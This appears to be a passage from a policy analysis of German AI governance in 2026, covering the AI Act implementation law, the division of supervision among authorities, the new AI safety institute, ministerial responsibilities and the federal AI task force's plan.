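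The states could still have delayed the law through the Bundesrat, but Pappelbaum (2026) reports in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that an attempt to call the mediation committee, where the two chambers negotiate over disputed bills, failed and the Bundesrat consented. The law appeared in the federal law gazette on 28 July (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) and took effect the next day, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

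The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) is the central authority for the AI Act in Germany, serving as market surveillance authority, contact point and complaints office (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It supervises AI in radio equipment and in several sensitive areas, including education, critical infrastructure and the management of workers. A start-up that sells software for sorting job applications would probably deal with this agency. Anyone who believes that such software broke the rules can also complain to the agency, which forwards the complaint if another authority is responsible.

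The agency also runs the AI trials in Wildberger's bill. In this regulatory sandbox, companies can develop and test a system while officials help them identify risks and work out the requirements. A service desk gives small companies a first estimate of their system's risk level under the Act.

Elsewhere, existing authorities supervise AI in the fields they already oversee, such as the financial regulator BaFin in finance and the state media authorities in the media. The Bundesnetzagentur says that the authority with the most relevant expertise should do the work and that companies should keep the contacts they know. For example, a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications already explains its risk models to BaFin. A new AI authority would first have to learn about banking, and the bank would have to answer to two supervisors.

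But many authorities then apply the same AI Act. BaFin might accept a weekly check of sample decisions as human oversight, while the Federal Network Agency might expect a person to look at every rejected job applicant. The difference might have good reasons, or the two offices might have read the same words differently. A company that sells to both banks and employers would have to find out which was the case.

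The law creates a coordination and competence centre at the Federal Network Agency to support the other authorities in difficult cases. eco (2026), the internet industry association, welcomed the agency's central role and acknowledged that the law also creates a committee of the federal and state governments, but objected that the centre cannot give the other authorities instructions. The objection is partly self-interested, since eco's members would benefit from one interpretation for the whole country, but the weakness is real, because the centre can only try to persuade BaFin if the two disagree.

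Giving the centre the power to overrule other authorities would be hard because the state media authorities do not belong to the federal government and are meant to be independent of it. Bitkom accepted the network for a similar practical reason. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, noted in *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) that responsibilities were already widely spread across the federal government, the states and individual industries. Bitkom supported the arrangement again on the day of the vote, in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). The law has applied for only four months, which is too short to tell whether enforcement is uneven.

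Germany was meanwhile trying to change the Act itself. The AI roadmap, which the research ministry published, sets out the government's position in the EU negotiations, even though Wildberger leads on the Act. The government wanted simpler risk and quality management for industries that already have their own product rules, and it wanted transparency duties phased in for industrial uses. It said this should not reduce protection. That is plausible where a machine builder would otherwise document the same danger twice, but less so where the AI Act requires a check that the product rules lack.

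### The AI safety institute

The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to found a German AI safety institute, and Wildberger presented it the next day. The decision came just over two years after Germany endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes in Seoul in May 2024.

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The institute began as a "virtual" body made up of existing capacity at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. A Digital Ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that this core was operating. On 31 August the government formally announced the institute's start in Berlin, which *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) also covers.

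The BSI handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly, according to Berlin's business promotion site, Invest in Berlin. They examine what leading models can do in cyberattacks and, increasingly, whether people could lose control of powerful systems. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) adds that the institute is to review laws for use in a crisis and exchange knowledge with other countries. In a later phase, the government wants it to cover more subjects and share security findings with companies and civil society.

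Responsibility for the institute is also divided. The Digital Ministry and the interior ministry set it up together, and both joined the Chancellery in choosing Berlin as its location. One of its two agencies comes under the interior ministry and the other under the economics ministry. Bitkom (2026) had wanted the institute attached to the Digital Ministry, with one clear lead. The research ministry is not among the founders, although it funds research centres with relevant expertise and the head of one of them, the DFKI, had called for such an institute.

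The institute has no power to enforce rules, on the reasoning that a developer may be more willing to show an unreleased model to scientists than to a regulator. Pralle and colleagues doubt that the present arrangement reassures developers enough, because both agencies have enforcement powers elsewhere. A company might fear that the Federal Network Agency would use what it learned in confidence to ask the European Commission to act against the company. The researchers suggest that the institute share with the two agencies only general findings that do not concern a particular developer. That would be difficult while the institute consists of those agencies' own staff.

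They also see pay as a problem, because federally funded bodies normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, and AI experts can earn far more in industry. They would prefer the institute to be a limited company owned by the federal government, modelled on SPRIND. A special law lets SPRIND make exceptions on pay for compelling reasons and carry 30 percent of its annual federal funding over into later years. Being a limited company would not by itself give the institute these freedoms, so the Bundestag would have to grant them.

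On 27 October 2026 the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the organisation, staff or funding of Germany's AI safety institute, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Funding proposals range from 60 million to at least 75 million euros, while the British institute has 66 million pounds a year. A week later the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie warned in *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) that the German institute must not remain a name and a few virtually pooled posts at the BSI. The government may be right to build it up gradually, since a small team can learn what it needs before it hires. But that team can hardly offer specialists long-term jobs while the employer, salary scale and permanent location are all undecided.

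## Should AI policy be divided, joined or run from the Chancellery?

Germany has ended up with parts of all three arrangements. In May 2025 Merz left AI research funding with Bär and gave Wildberger the AI Act along with most other digital policy. Fourteen months later the Chancellery brought the ministries together in a task force to align the AI projects each had been running on its own. The task force delivered a joint plan on time in November 2026. Critics found little new in it, and it overlaps with the AI roadmap the research ministry had published six months earlier.

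### The case for each arrangement

When a government divides AI policy by function, one ministry pays to develop the technology, while another sets the rules and brings AI into public offices. Bär made the main argument for her ministry's share in her first Bundestag speech as minister, when she asked for all technology and innovation policy to be handled by one ministry. This groups AI with quantum technologies and microelectronics, which are similarly hard to turn from laboratory research into products, rather than with broadband or online forms.

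Bitkom wanted to bring digital policy together instead. It campaigned for a digital ministry before the February 2025 election and set out detailed terms that April in *Digitalaufsicht und Verwaltungsmodernisierung*. Bitkom wanted the ministry's core subjects to be general digital policy, public administration, networks, digital regulation, the digital economy and federal IT. It also wanted the ministry to have rights to coordinate the others and enough money of its own. Research funding was not among the core subjects, so even this ministry would have left Bär's grants and laboratories where they were.

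Merz granted most of these wishes. Responding to the decree, Bitkom (2025) welcomed the subjects moved to the Digital Ministry and counted AI among them, although the decree gives Wildberger only the AI Act by name. If an association with more than 2,200 member companies read the decree that way, a small company could easily do the same. Bitkom still wanted a proper digital check of new laws and a strong budget with responsibility for investment.

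The third arrangement leaves every ministry its tasks and relies on the Chancellery to align them. In a letter inviting state secretaries to the task force, the Chancellery argued that Germany would become an "AI nation" faster if the ministries agreed on aims, pooled resources and coordinated more efficiently, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce*, a report by the news agency dts that draws on Politico. This arrangement requires the least change, which is attractive in the middle of a term because moving departments again would mean another year of talks about posts and budgets.

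### Why digital projects get stuck

Kühl (2025), in *Anspruchssenkung, Verinselung und Gremienvervielfältigung*, puts more weight on how ministries work than on their defence of their own interests when explaining why digital projects fail in Germany. People often blame such self-interest, an explanation Kühl considers true but incomplete. If self-interest is the main cause, a strong digital minister or a determined chancellor could solve much of the problem. The article appeared in the first 2025 issue of the social science journal *Leviathan*, so its evidence predates Merz's decree.

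The study rests on 45 interviews with staff of seven federal ministries, the Chancellery, the Bundestag, the council that reviews the costs of new laws, and agencies and companies under the ministries. The interviewees ranged from case officers to heads of department. The researchers first asked for contacts from the state secretaries of three ministries with coordinating roles, and those contacts suggested others. During each interview, the researchers took notes that the interviewee could see and correct. Such interviews are a good way to learn how officials experience their work, but they cannot show how often projects fail. People recommended by a state secretary may also judge their ministry more kindly than their colleagues would.

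Kühl distinguishes between laws, funding programmes and the digitalisation of public offices. For a law, the lead ministry circulates a draft and the other ministries enter their changes. Every ministry involved has to sign before the cabinet can discuss the bill, so any of them can block it. Officials usually avoid this by making the bill less ambitious until nobody objects.

Funding is much easier. Once parliament has given the money to one ministry, its officials have no reason to involve another, and a single official can run a programme worth tens of millions of euros with the help of an outside agency. Kühl calls this *Verinselung*, roughly "turning into islands". Neither weak compromises nor isolated programmes work well for digitalising public offices, because they don't get several authorities to change their procedures at the same time, as an online service may require.

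On this account, the 2025 division suits AI research, because Bär's ministry mainly hands out money and can do that without Wildberger. It works less well for helping small companies, where the research, economics and labour ministries each have their own centres. Officials in one ministry have little reason to close a centre even if another ministry runs a better one.

Merging ministries would not remove the boundaries, because Kühl found similar ones between units within a ministry. The interviewers regularly heard the saying that a good civil servant first checks whether a matter is his responsibility. But a minister can settle a dispute between two units of the same ministry, whereas two ministers who disagree have to negotiate or go to the chancellor. Bitkom made the same point about supervision, arguing that a superior within one authority can decide faster than several authorities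 can agree, if they agree at all. Joining tasks therefore helps most where somebody has to choose between conflicting claims, as with the AI Act, and least where officials award grants.

### Promotion and regulation

A ministry that wants more AI start-ups may write lenient rules for them, which is a reason to keep promotion and regulation apart. But officials who fund AI models learn how the models work, and they could help improve the rules if they worked in the same ministry as the people who write them.

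The German arrangement is a poor test of either argument, because Merz separated research from regulation but left much of the promotion of AI in the same ministry as regulation. Wildberger leads on the AI Act, but he is also responsible for the digital economy and invited everyone to join "Team Ja" in November. Bär's ministry, meanwhile, published the AI roadmap, which includes the changes the government wants to the AI Act.

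Bitkom wanted to go further and turn the digital departments of the Federal Network Agency into a new authority under the Digital Ministry alone. That ministry would fund enforcement from its own budget, so that it would be clear which ministry was responsible. Merz instead left the agency under the economics ministry, now led by Katherina Reiche. Her ministry therefore oversees most of the enforcement of a law that Wildberger is in charge of.

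Bitkom's plan had exceptions. BaFin and the vehicle authority would have kept their part in supervision, the data protection and competition authorities would have kept their powers, and independent bodies would have done the work where the law demands independence from ministers. That independence probably matters more than which ministry is in charge. Someone who complains about software that rejected their job application needs an authority that can rule against a company the minister has just praised, and a separate research ministry does not provide one.

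### The AI task force

Accounts differ on who set up the task force. The dts report from 1 July 2026 names the Chancellery, while a report by the news agency dpa in Pforzheimer Zeitung, *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* (2026), names the National Security Council. Both may be right, since the chancellor chairs the council. The council could have made the decision and the Chancellery could have sent the invitations.

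The letter attributed the timing to technological and geopolitical developments "of the last weeks and months", which it said had shown how much AI mattered for security and competitiveness. One of them was probably a US export order from mid-June. According to Bitkom's *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company switched both off at short notice. The shutdown was temporary, but it showed that a US decision could suddenly cut German companies off from a tool. A German response would involve at least the foreign, economics, digital and research ministries.

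Every federal ministry was to send one state secretary, the rank below the minister, to the task force. They first met on 2 July. *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (Hesse, 2026) names Markus Richter, Wildberger's state secretary, as the head of the task force. Under the task force, five working groups dealt with frontier AI, AI safety, infrastructure, society and the use of AI. The Digital Ministry had a seat in all five and coordinated them.

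So the Chancellery convened the task force but did not run it. It lent its authority to the Digital Ministry, which cannot give orders to other ministries. This mixture of the second and third arrangements kept reasonably well to the timetable. The letter had asked for a coherent set of measures by October and a settled position by the digital summit, and the report was ready for the summit on 2 and 3 November. It may have helped that the members were state secretaries and met in person at the start. Kühl found that state secretaries often do so only after written comments and telephone calls have failed.

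The research ministry formally had only one seat, like every other member, although it funds most of the AI research in question. The AI roadmap lists the research ministry or SPRIND, and never the Digital Ministry, beside each milestone on new AI models, yet the Digital Ministry coordinated the working group on frontier AI. Wildberger presented the report because his ministry had led the work. His ministry had also taken over responsibility for the digital summit in 2025, as Bitkom noted at the time.

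### Two plans in six months

The report contains 18 key measures. According to Hesse, they are meant to spread AI in companies and public offices, build computing infrastructure, secure access to the most advanced models, train and keep specialists, and make the use of AI safe. In *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, Menzel (2026) describes the report as the task force's first joint roadmap.

But the ministries had already worked together on the High-Tech Agenda's roadmaps that spring. According to Bionity's *German government publishes technology roadmaps for six key technologies*, the research, economics, digital, labour and transport ministries shared responsibility for the content. They had also held 26 meetings with the states, researchers, companies and others, whereas the task force included only ministries. Germany now has two federal plans for AI up to 2030. The table compares Hightech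 Agenda Deutschland's *HTAD Roadmap 1.0 Künstliche Intelligenz* with the targets that dpa reported from the task force.

| Subject | AI roadmap, May 2026 | Task force, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output earned with AI | 10 percent by 2030 | Over 10 percent by 2030 |
| AI start-ups | Four times as many as in 2025 by 2030 | Three times as many by 2030 |
| Smaller companies | Over 50 percent of smaller manufacturers using AI in core processes by 2029 | 55 percent of small and medium-sized companies using AI by 2030 |
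| Large companies | No milestone | 80 percent using AI by 2030 |
| Public offices | Number of AI-based services and offers | 90 percent of federal authorities using at least one AI application for core tasks by 2030 |

The two start-up targets may conflict. If the task force also started from about 1,000 start-ups in 2025, its target is only 3,000 instead of the roadmap's 4,000, and the ministries would have lowered their ambitions as Kühl describes. If it started from a later count of about 1,330, the two targets match. Officials should say which count the task force used, because founders and investors cannot tell.

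The target for public offices is better than the roadmap's because anyone can check it, but an authority with a single AI tool would count towards it. The targets for companies look modest beside the industry's demands. Bitkom's *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025) called for 90 percent of companies to see a clear benefit in AI and profit from it within four years.

For advanced models, the task force chose an approach with four parts, which the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a civil society organisation, has described in detail:

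- "sovereign" access to the most powerful models in the world
- capable models from Europe and partner countries, as a fallback
- specialised models for industries in which German companies have better data and know-how than others
- research on new kinds of AI and chips that might let Germany overtake the leaders

The organisation sees the first part as a decision to keep using American suppliers under a new label. That seems right, but it is hard to see what else a German company should use in the meantime, and the fallback is a sensible precaution after the events of June. According to dpa, the government wants to work more closely with France and Canada on alternatives. The organisation fears that the three European parts could merely disguise the continued use of American suppliers, and it expects the funding to show whether the government is serious about them.

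### Old measures and missing money

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie noted that many of the measures had already appeared in earlier coalition agreements and digital strategies, including EU funding programmes, shared data spaces, the data centre strategy, gigafactories, easier immigration for skilled workers and the AI safety institute. All the ministries now backed the institute's expansion, which was new.

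This part of the criticism is a little unfair, because the Chancellery had first of all asked for a stocktaking of existing measures. A single list is useful if it leads someone to cut the duplicates. The objection about money is stronger. The organisation found that the new projects still lacked funding or legal substance, although the task force itself calls the next 12 to 18 months decisive. State secretaries cannot approve their own budget, but they could have proposed a sum for each measure and left the decision to the Bundestag. Neither dpa nor Hesse reports a sum or a lead ministry for the individual measures. Both would matter a great deal, since a measure is easy to postpone when no single ministry is responsible for it.

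The organisation was most puzzled that the report contains little or nothing on EU laws such as the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act on large online platforms, and the planned Cloud and AI Development Act. The division between ministries cannot explain this gap, because Wildberger's ministry leads on the AI Act and also led the task force, so it could have written a chapter on the subject without outside expertise. The government may have wanted to avoid committing itself while it was still trying to change the AI Act in Brussels.

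A search found no direct reply from the government to these objections, but its plans for following up the report partly answer them. The task force will continue to meet at least every three months, and officials will monitor progress and adjust the measures if necessary. Kühl regards additional coordinating bodies as a stopgap that leaves the structure of the ministries unchanged. Quarterly meetings can still help if a state secretary has to explain there why a project is late. However, most of the targets are due in 2030, a year after the current parliamentary term ends, when different people may be attending.

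### Education as a second case

In May 2025, Merz also separated schools and vocational training from research by moving them to Karin Prien's education and family ministry. The research ministry lost a whole department and parts of others as a result, according to the government's answer to the Greens that August.

In principle, this division is cleaner than the one for AI, because schools and laboratories are usually easy to tell apart. But AI skills belong to both fields. The AI roadmap lists five ministries beside its milestone for wider access to AI and AI skills, and Prien's is not one of them. Her ministry appears beside only one of the 25 milestones, the one on women in AI. Bionity also lists it as a contributor to the roadmaps, not as one of the five ministries responsible for their content.

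For schools this may not matter much, since the federal states run them. It matters more for vocational training, where the federal government has a larger say. If a training course for machine operators should include AI, the ministry that knows the technology now has to arrange it with the one that knows the course. Before May 2025, one minister could have told two departments to do it. The task force, in which Prien's ministry had a seat, was a chance to fix this, and its report lists training specialists among its aims.

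### Disputes and shared risks

A search found no documented public dispute between Bär, Wildberger and Reiche over responsibility for AI. The nearest thing is the slow negotiation between the research and economics ministries in summer 2025, though slow talks do not prove a quarrel. The ministers may still have disagreed in private. Kühl notes that officials like to use the telephone for preliminary talks they would rather keep out of the files.

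The three ministers depend on each other. An AI gigafactory in Germany needs a bid, which Bär's ministry helps to prepare. The gigafactory also fits into Wildberger's plans for data centres and needs a lot of electricity, which is Reiche's field. Unternehmen-Heute reported that Reiche wanted to connect data centres to the grid faster. If the connection comes late, Bär and Wildberger will miss their targets through no fault of their own.

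Responsibility for risks is harder to assign, because often no project or budget shows whose job they are. In July 2026 Bitkom called on the government to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people in all or nearly all mental abilities. It considered AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation among the dangers. Bitkom saw no comprehensive preparation by the government. It welcomed the task force as a first step and wanted it, or a similar body, to take up AGI next. None of Bitkom's own six recommendations names a minister for the dangers. They are mostly about data centres, capital, data and talent, which would help its members whether or not AGI arrives.

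Suppose an amateur could use a new foreign model to learn how to grow a dangerous virus. The interior ministry deals with attacks, the health ministry with outbreaks, the research ministry with biology laboratories and the Digital Ministry with the AI Act. Each could do its part properly while nobody checked how quickly the model was spreading. If Germany had the single digital ministry that Bitkom wanted, its minister would have to check, but would still need the interior and health ministries to act. If the Chancellery were in charge, the chancellor would be responsible for the result but would have no staff who can test a model.

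The government could close most of this gap without moving any departments by requiring one minister to report to the Bundestag on such risks as a whole. Wildberger would be the obvious choice because his ministry already coordinates the task force's AI safety group, but he would then have to warn the public about the technology he is asking it to adopt.
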